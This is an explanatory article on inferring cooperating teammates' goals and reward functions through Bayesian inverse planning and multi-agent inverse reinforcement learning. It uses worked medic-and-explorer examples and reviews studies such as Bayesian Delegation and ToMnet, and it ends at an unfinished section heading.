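# Inferring teammates' goals in cooperative tasks when behaviour is noisy and everyone is adapting

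## What it means to infer a teammate's goals from what they do

Goal inference means using another person's or machine's actions to work out what they are trying to achieve. Psychologists study it as an everyday human skill, and computer scientists try to build it into robots and software that work alongside people. Teams depend on it whenever their members cannot or do not say what they want, as when strangers meet on a job or a robot helps someone who is too busy to give it instructions. To coordinate, each member has to predict what the others will do, and predicting well usually requires some idea of their goals.

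### A medic and an explorer

Suppose a medic and an explorer are searching a building for victims and cannot talk to each other. Either can search a room, but only the medic can treat victims and get them ready to move. To evacuate a victim, both must be in the same room at the same time. This example comes from a simulation in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023), built to study teamwork between agents who know little about each other. The medic can also send a single signal that calls the explorer over. When the medic doesn't send it, each can learn about the other only from their movements and work.

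The usual vocabulary for such tasks comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone making one decision after another. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next. Here, it consists of where the two people are and the condition of each room, such as unsearched or holding a victim who is ready to leave. An *action* is something an agent can do in one step, such as moving, searching or evacuating. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every state.

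A *reward function* scores states and actions to represent what an agent wants. Wu and colleagues gave each of their agents a reward function made of weighted items. The medic's weights are 0.63 for evacuating victims, 0.19 for treating them and at most 0.06 for any other item, including searching. The explorer's weights are 0.50 for evacuating, 0.25 for searching and 0.25 for answering the medic's call. So both agents value evacuation most, but the explorer values searching much more than the medic does.

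*Planning* turns a reward function into behaviour. The agent works out where each course of action would lead, adds up the rewards along the way, usually counting later ones for a little less, and picks the course with the highest total. Suppose the explorer is in an unsearched room with another unsearched room next door, while the medic waits beside a ready victim two moves away in the other direction. The explorer looks three steps ahead and counts rewards at each step for 0.9 times as much as at the step before. Searching this room, moving next door and searching there is worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.453. Walking to the victim and helping to evacuate is worth 0.81 × 0.50, or 0.405, so the explorer searches. With the medic's reward weights for searching and evacuating, the totals would be 0.109 and 0.510, and the explorer would go straight to the victim.

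The explorer gains nothing by walking over to the medic if the medic is about to leave. A *best response* is the behaviour that does best given what the others are expected to do. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple way to find one, which is to treat the teammates' policies as fixed parts of the environment and then plan as if alone. The resulting plan is only as good as the expectations about those teammates, so the explorer has a practical reason to know what the medic wants.

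### Planning in reverse

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the human capacity to explain and predict what others do by attributing mental states to them, chiefly beliefs and desires, whether or not one can state the theory. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews evidence that infants between six and twelve months old already expect an actor to pursue a goal by the most efficient route, even after the surroundings change. Adults seem to rely on a richer version of the same assumption, that people tend to choose actions they believe will get them what they want.

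*Inverse planning* turns that assumption into a computation. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and the observer reverses it by working out how someone would behave under each goal they might have, then judging which goals make the observed actions sensible. Searching next door while a ready victim waits is sensible for someone with the explorer's weights but odd for someone with the medic's. One action rarely settles which goal the person has, so the observer keeps a probability for each candidate and revises it with each new action.

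Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes a wall blocked the direct way to a goal, and in others the wall had a gap. When the dot walked around a wall that had a gap, participants rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely. A dot that wanted that goal would have taken the short way, so the detour was evidence against it.

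The best inverse-planning model in that experiment, which allows for an occasional change of goal, correlated 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule (the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards) reached 0.96. The two give much the same answer on most trials. They differ when the latest moves fit two goals equally well and only the earlier path can decide between them, and on those trials people used the earlier path. The evidence for inverse planning over the crude rule therefore comes mainly from a minority of the animations.

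The idea has held up well enough that *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard cognitive model of theory of mind. It has also moved into engineering, where *AutoToM* (2025) describes an AI system that automatically builds models of this kind to answer questions about what someone believes or wants. Part of the appeal, as Shum and colleagues argue, is that knowledge of goals carries over to new situations in a way that statistics about movements do not. For example, knowing that the explorer likes to search is still useful in another building, but knowing that the explorer usually turns left is not.

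### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists arrived at a very similar problem through engineering. In reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the reward function behind recorded behaviour. A typical method proposes some reward weights, computes the behaviour they would produce, and adjusts the weights until that behaviour matches the record. Baker and colleagues treat "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as names for the same kind of inference. In practice, inverse planning usually means choosing among a few goals after watching a short episode, while inverse reinforcement learning usually means fitting reward weights to a larger set of recordings.

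The difficulty is that the answer is never unique. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, already treats this as the central issue and calls it degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, gives the bluntest case: a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour at all, since no action is then better than another. Doubling every reward is a less silly one. For the explorer above it gives:

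- Search both rooms: 0.453 becomes 0.905.
- Help evacuate: 0.405 becomes 0.810.

Searching is the best option under both reward functions, so an agent that always takes the best option will search in both cases. An observer can learn that the explorer prefers one thing to another, but not how strong that preference is in absolute terms.

That result holds only if the agent is perfectly reliable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also analyses agents that usually pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when the gap between options is large. Doubling the rewards widens every gap, so it changes how such an agent behaves. An observer can then tell the two reward functions apart, but only if they know how error-prone the agent is, because an agent that cares twice as much and is half as reliable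 will act in the same way.

Other ambiguities survive even then. Suppose the explorer gets a bonus for entering a certain room and pays it back on leaving, or when the task ends. If later rewards count in full, the bonus and the repayment cancel on every possible route, so no plan becomes better or worse, although the new reward function appears to include a fondness for that room. The general form, which researchers call *potential shaping*, is

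R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the discount on later rewards, and Φ any function that gives each state a number (zero where the task ends). Every choice of Φ yields another reward function with the same best policies. Nor does more data of the same kind help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the reward function stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a recent version of the limit for agents that choose with some randomness. With a fixed starting point and a fixed environment, behaviour pins the reward function down only up to potential shaping and up to changes in situations that the behaviour never reaches.

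How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the answer. If the medic only needs to predict the explorer in this building, any reward function that produces the explorer's behaviour will do, as Skalse and colleagues explain. The choice of reward function matters when the environment changes. An explorer who always begins in the east wing may prefer it or may just search whatever is nearest to the door, and nobody can tell which until the team comes in by another entrance. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on where an action leads, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can take almost any value wherever actions have different consequences in the new one. As a partial remedy, they suggest watching the same agent in several different environments.

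### Goals, beliefs and habits

Even a well-chosen reward function explains only part of what a teammate does. Suppose the medic walks past a room where a victim is lying and heads for the east wing. The medic may care more about searching than anyone assumed, or may believe, rightly or wrongly, that someone in the east wing is already waiting to leave. The medic may also be going there out of habit, having started there on every previous job. The medic's movements are the same in all three cases, but the explorer should respond differently to each.

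*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied how people separate goals from beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves the office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, then turns back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appeared in the scene.

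Across 73 such scenarios, the inferences of a model that considered desires and beliefs together correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A reduced version assumed that the student always knew where every truck was. It failed completely on beliefs, as expected, but its correlation for desires also fell to 0.72. Ignoring a teammate's beliefs can therefore make inferences about their desires less accurate.

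Habits are harder to spot. A habit is an action that someone repeats because it paid off before, without working out what it will lead to now. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an older experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food and then learned to associate the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued out of habit. An observer using inverse planning would infer that the rats that kept pressing wanted the food.

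Gershman and colleagues then tested whether people allow for habit when predicting what someone else will do. They showed 264 adults someone taking the shortest route between work and home, either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. The person was expected to take the shortcut by 94% of those who had watched two trips and 86% of those who had watched eight. People therefore allow for habit only a little, and probably too little, since in virtual-maze studies that Gershman and colleagues cite, most people overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions.

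Circumstances can also explain an action. Two people who bite from the same burrito may be very hungry, have no knife, or be a couple. Chen and colleagues built a model that weighs desire, physical setting and relationship against each other. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured the inferences people drew from such scenes.

### Individual preferences inside a shared task

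In the purest form of cooperation, teammates want the same thing, and one reward function covers the whole team. Shum and colleagues model this as *joint planning*, in which each member imagines a single planner who controls everybody and maximises the sum of their rewards, then plays their own part in that plan. Real teams more often share a main objective and differ on the rest, as the medic and the explorer do, so members still have to infer each other's goals.

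The difference is enough to change what the explorer does. On the explorer's own weights, searching the two rooms beat helping with the evacuation by 0.453 to 0.405. Adding the medic's reward raises the value of the evacuation to 0.81 × (0.50 + 0.63), or about 0.915, so a joint planner would send the explorer to the victim at once. A medic who assumes joint planning will wait for a partner who isn't coming, even though neither of them is being uncooperative. A medic who had worked out the explorer's actual preferences could treat someone else in the meantime. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason for inferring each member's reward function separately, because a record of who does what makes it hard to see whether mismatched preferences are hindering the team.

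Three further difficulties arise once the team is at work. People act noisily, so an odd move may reflect a preference or a mistake. A teammate's goal can change partway through the task, and evidence from before the change then points to the old goal. Teammates also adapt to one another, so each is interpreting behaviour that is partly a response to their own.

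## Keeping a probability distribution over a teammate's reward profiles

The medic cannot look up the explorer's reward weights, but it can list candidates in advance. Each candidate, called a *reward profile*, is a complete reward function, such as one that gives searching the most weight. The medic's *belief* assigns each profile a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The initial probabilities reflect what the medic already knows about explorers, or are equal if it knows nothing. The medic updates them each time the explorer acts.

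### The update rule

The medic's new belief in a profile is proportional to the old belief times the probability that someone with that profile would have done what the explorer just did:

b′(m) ∝ P(a | s, m) × b(m)

Here m is a profile, s is the state the explorer was in, a is the action, and b and b′ are the beliefs before and after it. P(a | s, m) is the *likelihood*. The symbol ∝ means that the medic computes the product for every profile and then divides each product by their total, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

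This is Bayes' rule, and the reason for it is short. The product P(a | s, m) × b(m) is the probability that the explorer has profile m and also takes action a. Once a has happened, the new belief in m is m's share of the total over all profiles. Over a longer sequence of actions the likelihoods multiply:

b_T(m) ∝ b_0(m) × P(a₁ | s₁, m) × P(a₂ | s₂, m) × … × P(a_T | s_T, m)

The product is correct only if the explorer keeps the same profile throughout and chooses each action based only on the current state. The final belief then depends on which actions the explorer took in which states, but not on their order. A profile whose probability reaches zero stays at zero whatever the explorer does next, so the medic should give every profile that might be true a probability above zero.

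*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used this rule to infer a moving figure's goal and to predict what the figure would do once its surroundings changed. The 2009 maze study by Baker and colleagues gave the approach its usual name, inverse planning. In that study, each candidate goal is a location, and the dot receives a penalty proportional to the length of each step until it arrives, so a dot that plans well takes the shortest path. Wu and colleagues apply the same rule to reward profiles to recover a whole team's rewards.

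### From a profile to the probability of an action

To use the rule, the medic needs to know how likely each action is for someone with a given profile, and that depends on where the action leads. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected future reward for taking it now and planning well from then on:

Q_m(s, a) = R_m(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q_m(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate reward under profile m. The second is the value of the best action a′ in each possible next state s′, averaged over those states according to their probabilities and discounted by γ.

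If the medic modelled the explorer as a perfect planner, who always takes the action with the highest Q-value, a single slip by the explorer would permanently reduce the true profile's probability to zero. The medic instead needs a likelihood that gives better actions higher probability and worse actions a lower but nonzero one.

Suppose that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their Q-values, and write f(d) for the odds when the gap is d. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so f(d₁ + d₂) = f(d₁) × f(d₂). The only continuous functions that behave this way (and give positive odds) are exponentials, f(d) = exp(βd). Each action's probability is therefore proportional to exp(βQ), which gives the *softmax* likelihood:

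P(a | s, m) = exp(β Q_m(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_m(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions the explorer could have taken, and β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action gets nearly all the probability. If the medic assumes the wrong β, every likelihood will be wrong, which makes the belief wrong too.

One action can reveal a lot about a teammate's weights, as the explorer's earlier choice between searching two rooms and helping to evacuate a victim shows. The totals for that choice are Q-values. On the explorer's own weights, searching scores 0.453 and helping scores 0.405; on the medic's weights, the scores are 0.109 and 0.510. With β = 10 and no other options, the chance of searching is 62% on the explorer's weights and about 2% on the medic's. If the medic is unsure which of these two sets of weights the explorer has, seeing one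 search should multiply the odds on the explorer's own weights by about 35.

### Three profiles and two actions

Suppose the medic has called for help and the explorer has four options: move towards the call, search a room, wait or leave. The medic considers three profiles. A helper mostly moves towards calls, a searcher mostly searches, and a random teammate takes each option a quarter of the time. The random profile is equivalent to a reward of zero everywhere, and the medic can assign it more probability when the explorer's actions fit neither of the other two.

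All three start at one third. The explorer first moves towards the call and then searches a room.

| Profile | Likelihood of moving towards the call | Belief after the move | Likelihood of searching | Belief after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.20 | 0.514 |
| Searcher | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.257 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.238 | 0.25 | 0.229 |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, the first update depends only on the likelihoods. They add up to 1.05, so the profile with likelihood 0.70 gets a probability of 0.70 / 1.05 = 0.667. For the second update, the medic multiplies each belief by the new likelihood, which gives 0.133, 0.067 and 0.060, and divides each product by their total, 0.260.

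The explorer has now done one thing typical of a helper and one typical of a searcher, yet the helper profile is still twice as probable. Searchers rarely answer calls, so the move towards the call favoured the helper profile by seven to one. Helpers sometimes search, so the search favoured the searcher profile by only three and a half to one.

To predict the next action, the medic should average over the profiles, as Baker and colleagues do, weighting each by its current probability. The chance that the explorer answers another call is then 0.514 × 0.70 + 0.257 × 0.10 + 0.229 × 0.25, or about 0.44. A medic who picked the most probable profile would put the chance at 0.70 and be far too confident after two actions.

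### A teammate who is not on the list

An explorer who values helping and searching equally would be more likely to produce this behaviour than any of the three profiles. Suppose such a person does each 45% of the time. If the medic had started with four equally likely profiles, the two actions would have raised this one to 0.43, with the helper at 0.29, the searcher at 0.15 and the random profile at 0.13. With only the original three, the medic gets 0.514 for the helper, 0.257 for the searcher and 0.229 for the random profile. The medic can't tell from these probabilities that a better explanation is missing, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed profiles with one another.

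More evidence makes this worse. If the explorer keeps alternating between calls and searches, the medic's false belief in the helper profile reaches 95% after ten actions and 99.9% after twenty. The mistake is still easy to find by comparing the favoured profile's predictions with what happened. A helper should search about four times in twenty actions, but this explorer searched ten times.

The experiments by Baker and colleagues show how much a model's match with people's judgements depends on the list of goals it considers. Their simplest model allows only one fixed location as the goal of each path. In the first experiment, its correlation with people's answers was 0.82, compared with 0.97 for the best model. In the second, 16 new participants saw the path up to its last judgement point and then said what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. The fixed-goal model has to give the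 same answer for every moment of a path, and its correlation fell to 0.57, while a model that lets the goal change reached 0.95.

In a third experiment, 23 participants watched a dot travel to a visible goal up to four times and then chose which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some conditions the dot kept making a detour through the same spot. People concluded that it wanted to stop there on the way and predicted another detour. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, and its correlation with their judgements was −0.03. A model that also allows for one stop on the way reached 0.96.

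A longer list of possible goals also carries a risk, because a goal with enough imagined stops can explain any small deviation in a path. Baker and colleagues therefore give complicated goals a lower prior probability. A stop becomes believable only when it explains a large detour, or the same detour from several starting points.

Some recent work tries to avoid a fixed list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. It instead infers small computer programs, which can express an order of steps or a constraint on where things go. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe as brittle those methods that assume a predefined set of goals. Their kitchen robot combines what people do with what they say, and asks a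 question when the answer should be informative enough to justify the interruption. Asking seems sensible for the medic's problem too, since a teammate who values both things could say so in a sentence.

### What the belief can range over

The medic's profiles are whole reward functions, but the same update works for anything that makes some actions more likely than others. The choice of what to infer matters most when the situation changes.

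| The belief ranges over | What it can predict in a new situation | What it cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | How the teammate will trade one thing against another when distances or costs change | Choices that depend on something the weights leave out |
| Goals | A new route to the same goal when a wall or door moves | What the teammate will do after reaching it |
| Sub-tasks | The next few moves of the current job, in any layout | Which job the teammate will prefer later |
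| Skills | How the teammate will carry out a familiar routine | Behaviour outside the library of skills |
| Policies | Actions in states like those already seen | Actions in unfamiliar states, where past behaviour gives no guide |

Reward weights carry over best to new situations, but they are also the hardest to infer. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen give the example of Janice, who takes tea when the coffee is on a high shelf. The next day the tea is higher up and the coffee higher still, and Janice climbs on a stool to get tea. On the third day both are within easy reach, and she takes coffee. Her first two choices reflected a dislike of climbing, but an observer who considered only her taste in drinks would have become more confident with each of them that she preferred tea.

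Zhang and colleagues tested a model that keeps a probability distribution over two continuous reward values. Ten participants saw five pictures of each of eight simulated robots travelling to a red or a blue charging station, and judged which station each robot preferred. One robot kept choosing red when red was closer, and only the last picture revealed that it preferred blue. The model could not calculate its likelihoods directly, so it simulated robots with many different reward values and compared their paths with the real one. Without being fitted to the participants' answers, the model accounted for 78% of the variation in them (R² = 0.78), though its judgments were somewhat more cautious than the participants'.

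A belief over skills is easier to maintain than one over reward profiles, but it captures less. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that tracks which skill from a library an unfamiliar teammate is using, assuming the skill stays the same over a short window of steps. This is enough to avoid getting in the way or duplicating work, but it would not let the medic predict whether the explorer will want to search tomorrow.

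### Bayesian Delegation

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian Delegation, a complete system built around a belief over sub-tasks. Two or three simulated cooks prepare a dish in a small kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. They chop tomatoes or lettuce, plate the food and deliver it. The cooks see everything in the kitchen but cannot communicate. They share one reward function, so they have no differences in preference to discover and only have to work out who is doing what.

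The belief covers *joint allocations*, meaning complete assignments of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two vegetables to chop, there are four:

- The first cook takes the tomato and the second takes the lettuce.
- The first cook takes the lettuce and the second takes the tomato.
- Both work on the tomato.
- Both work on the lettuce.

Each cook updates the probability of an allocation, ta, after seeing the history of states and actions, H:

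P(ta | H) ∝ P(ta) × Π P(a_t | s_t, ta)

The likelihood of everyone's actions at a given moment is the product of one softmax term per cook, based on the Q-value of that cook's action for the sub-task the allocation gives them. The starting probability P(ta) is zero if an allocation includes a sub-task that cannot begin yet, such as plating a tomato that nobody has chopped. Among the remaining allocations, it is higher for those the cooks can finish quickly. Whenever the set of possible sub-tasks changes, each cook resets its belief to P(ta) and loses what it had learned about its partners.

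Each cook also ignores what it privately knows about its own intentions and watches the team, itself included, as an outsider would, so all the cooks reason from the same evidence. It then picks the most probable allocation of sub-tasks and does its own part. If the others have different sub-tasks, the cook predicts their moves by planning for them as if everyone else stood still, and then plans a best response. If it shares a sub-task, it plans jointly with the others working on it, which lets two cooks on opposite sides of a counter pass food across it.

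Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler systems. "Uniform priors" updates in the same way but starts with equal probabilities. "Fixed beliefs" starts with the same probabilities as Bayesian Delegation but never updates them. "Divide and conquer" rules out shared sub-tasks, and "greedy" picks whatever it can finish fastest and ignores its teammates. Each system ran 20 times in each of nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. The table shows the average number of steps, where fewer is better, and the last column shows the correlation with human judgements.

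| System | Two identical cooks | Three identical cooks | Two cooks, unfamiliar partner | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 | 0.779 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 0.689 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 0.686 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 | 0.556 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 | 0.172 |

Bayesian Delegation came first in every column, but with two cooks, most of its advantage came from a good first guess about who should do what, and less from updating beliefs. Pairs who never revised their beliefs finished only 2.3 steps later than pairs using Bayesian Delegation, a gap about the size of its standard error. Pairs who started from equal probabilities and revised them took 15 steps longer than Bayesian Delegation.

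Two cooks with fixed beliefs also undid their own previous move 2.6 times per run, compared with 1.0 for Bayesian Delegation. With three cooks, the gap in completion time grew to almost seven steps. Updating beliefs also helped when cooks needed each other's help and could do the work in several orders. In the kitchen with a full divider, neither cook can make a salad alone, and it can be assembled in three orders. Cooks who did not update often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, each unable to complete the merge until the other put something down.

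The unfamiliar partners were the other four systems in the table. With these partners, Bayesian Delegation, uniform priors and fixed beliefs took similar numbers of steps, with standard errors of about 0.8 steps. Bayesian Delegation helped most when the partner was poor. Replacing one of two greedy cooks with a Bayesian Delegation cook reduced the steps needed from 71.1 to 58.9.

Wang and colleagues compared the system's inferences with people's judgements, but no one cooked with it. They showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked each person for 51 judgements of how likely various allocations were. Bayesian Delegation came closest to their answers. Wang and colleagues had chosen its β of 1.3 to fit these same judgements, which helped somewhat, but they did not otherwise train it on human behaviour.

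Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a cook doesn't know when its part of a shared sub-task is over. After passing the last vegetable across the counter, it keeps planning for that sub-task when it could start on something else. They also expect larger groups to need hierarchies, norms and conventions, because inferring everyone's intentions at every moment gets harder as the team grows.

### Planning, trained networks and language models

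Bayesian Delegation gets its likelihoods by planning for every candidate sub-task, so the observer needs no recordings of the teammate and can start at once in a new kitchen. However, the method needs an accurate model of the kitchen and a lot of computation. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, each simulation with two cooks took roughly three hours on one processor core.

An observer can instead learn from examples how teammates behave. The simplest way is to count how often each action accompanied each skill. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* estimates its likelihoods this way, adding a small constant to every count so that a previously unseen action does not permanently rule out a skill.

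*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) takes learning further with a neural network, ToMnet. One part of the network condenses a few of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes its character. Another condenses what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A third uses both to predict the agent's next action and which object it will end up taking. The general expectations the network learns from training on many agents serve as the starting belief, and the character description serves as the updated one, without a list of profiles or explicit use of Bayes' rule.

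In a test with agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five moves, the network's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian answer. It predicted the kind of agent it had trained on more accurately than other kinds. A network that had seen only very predictable agents treated new ones as predictable too. This is the same problem as the medic's missing profile, but it is harder to notice because the list of profiles is implicit in the training data.

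ToMnet also learned to predict what an agent will do when it hasn't noticed a change, which a planner would need an explicit rule for. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents that could see only part of their surroundings, then moved an agent's favourite object while the agent was too far away to notice. The network predicted that the agent would go back to the old location. It made the same kind of prediction even when no objects had moved during training. These experiments all used small grid worlds with one agent at a time, so they don't show how well the method would work in a team.

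Language models can provide likelihoods without solving a planning problem for each goal or training on a particular kind of partner. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tried this on a building task in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. A person and a robot arm assemble nine coloured pieces into a structure that must match two flat pictures, one for each viewing direction, and each partner sees only one of the pictures. The robot considers four pictures that the person might have and starts with a probability of 0.25 for each.

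For each candidate picture of the goal, a small language model (GPT-5.4 nano) predicts what the person would do if that were the goal. Another call to the model compares these predictions with what the person has done, and the resulting match score replaces the likelihood. A separate program checks that every move the robot proposes is physically possible.

Five graduate students completed the task in an average of 5.2 steps with this robot and 6.4 steps with an otherwise identical version that lacked goal inference. Their average trust score was 68.6 before the experiment and rose to 84.9 with goal inference and 81.1 without it. The average probability of the correct picture rose at each of the two updates.

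A third robot used a policy from reinforcement learning, in which two programs had practised together. Only one of the five participants finished the task with it, and the other four gave up in frustration. The average of 10.2 steps therefore mostly measures how long people kept trying. Trust fell to 57.1. In simulation, the same kind of policy finished in five steps in all ten trials with its practice partner, but failed every time with the language-model planner. Two language-model planners working together succeeded in 60% of trials, taking 12 steps on average.

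These results are encouraging for the method but provide little evidence of how accurate the beliefs are. Five people are too few to establish a difference of 1.2 steps. The comparison step also uses the person's whole history, and the update multiplies its score into a belief that already reflects the earlier actions, so those actions may be counted more than once. Mangalindan and colleagues list better-calibrated uncertainty as future work. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) instead uses the probability that the language model itself assigns to the observed action under each hypothesis. That gives an actual probability for the update, although it is only as good as the model's knowledge of how people behave.

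### What the teammate expects of everyone else

The likelihoods depend on what the explorer expects the medic to do, however the medic obtains them. Setting off towards the ready victim is worth 0.405 to the explorer if the explorer is certain the medic will be there, but only 0.081 if the explorer thinks the chance is 20%. The expectation matters even when it is wrong, because people plan with the expectations they have.

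This changes what the medic can learn from a search. With β = 10, an explorer who is certain the medic will wait searches 62% of the time if it has the explorer's own weights and 2% of the time if it has the medic's, which gave the earlier factor of 35. If the explorer thinks there is only a 20% chance that the medic will wait, the rates rise to 98% and 52%, and the factor drops to less than two. A medic who overlooks this will attribute searches to a strong preference for searching when they come from the explorer's doubt that the medic will wait.

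The medic can remedy this by including the explorer's expectations in the hypotheses, so that the likelihood becomes P(a | s, m, e), where e is what the explorer expects. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* similarly scores each goal together with a belief about where objects are. With three profiles and three possible expectations, the medic has nine combinations to compare instead of three, and several may fit the explorer's actions equally well.

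Some goals are about other people. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended inverse planning to cases where one agent wants to help or obstruct another, for instance in getting up a hill. A helper needs some idea of what the other agent is trying to do, and an observer has to take that idea into account. For example, an explorer who brings the wrong equipment may be trying to help but have misunderstood a teammate's goal.

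An early version of Bayesian Delegation could deadlock because its agents modelled each other too simply. In a conference abstract, also from 2020, Wang and colleagues tested cooks who could infer each other's sub-tasks but could not plan jointly. When two met in a narrow passage, each often stepped aside because it expected the other to come through, and neither did. Cooks who made no inferences sometimes did as well or better, because acting without regard for the other broke the deadlock. Each inferring cook had predicted its partner's path without allowing for the partner's own predictions. Allowing for them means modelling the partner's model of oneself, and the number of such layers is the *order* of theory of mind.

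## Recovering the rewards of a team whose members are still learning about each other

The medic has to work out what the explorer wants while both are busy. Someone who studies the team afterwards has a different problem. Suppose a trainer has recordings of a medic and an explorer who had met that morning, and wants to know why they kept getting in each other's way. The trainer can replay every move as often as necessary, but wants to find reward weights for both people rather than just pick the closest profile from a list.

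In *multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, an analyst estimates a separate reward function for each team member from *trajectories*, which are step-by-step records of the state and everyone's actions.

### Why earlier methods assumed that teammates know each other

If one person is working alone, the analyst needs only the reward weights to compute the behaviour to compare with the recording. For a team, the analyst also needs to know what each member expected of the others, which the recording doesn't show.

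Most methods get around this by assuming that the team is in equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no member could do better by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs. Each member is then responding to what the others actually do, so the analyst can use the medic's recorded behaviour as what the explorer expects the medic to do. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) defines five versions of the problem for two players, each with a different assumption of this kind. In one, the players cooperate to maximise their total reward, and in another they play a Nash equilibrium. The analyst has to know which assumption fits or estimate it accurately.

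An analyst can also infer little about rewards from an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt stag, the analyst can conclude only that neither would have gained by switching to hare while the other kept hunting stag. The analyst still doesn't know how they would value both hunting hare. One reward function that fits makes stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, which removes the difficulty of coordinating. Another adds equilibria in which the two hunt different animals.

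Freihaut and Ramponi propose assuming that agents choose with some randomness, as in the softmax rule. Every option then appears occasionally in the recordings, and its frequency is evidence of its value. They also argue that games of this kind have only one equilibrium, but this is true only if there is enough randomness. For example, two hunters who almost never make mistakes could still settle on either animal.

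Their analysis also gives an upper limit on how much data the analyst needs, and the limit grows with the number of combinations of actions. In the rescue simulation, the medic has nine actions and the explorer has six, which makes 54 combinations. A second explorer would raise that to 324.

### What goes wrong when teammates have just met

Teammates could reach an equilibrium by calculating it, if they know each other's rewards, or perhaps by practising together for a long time. People who have just met have done neither, and as Wu and colleagues point out, their expectations of each other keep changing during the recording.

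An analyst who assumes that a team is in equilibrium may mistake a misunderstanding for a preference. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives an example with two cars. One driver wants to move into the other's lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other is aiming for, so both hold back and the lane change stalls. An analyst who assumes that the drivers know each other's aims could easily conclude that both want to stay where they are.

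A method can drop the equilibrium and still make the troublesome assumption that people know each other's rewards. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) models drivers with different orders of theory of mind. An order-0 driver is short-sighted, an order-1 driver responds to an order-0 driver, and so on. The method infers each driver's order by Bayes' rule over the course of each recording, and adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded driving more likely. On real traffic data, it explained drivers' behaviour better than an older approach in which the analyst decides beforehand who leads and who follows. But each modelled driver still predicts the other using the other's actual reward weights, so it is never wrong about what the other wants.

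### How MIRL-ToM works

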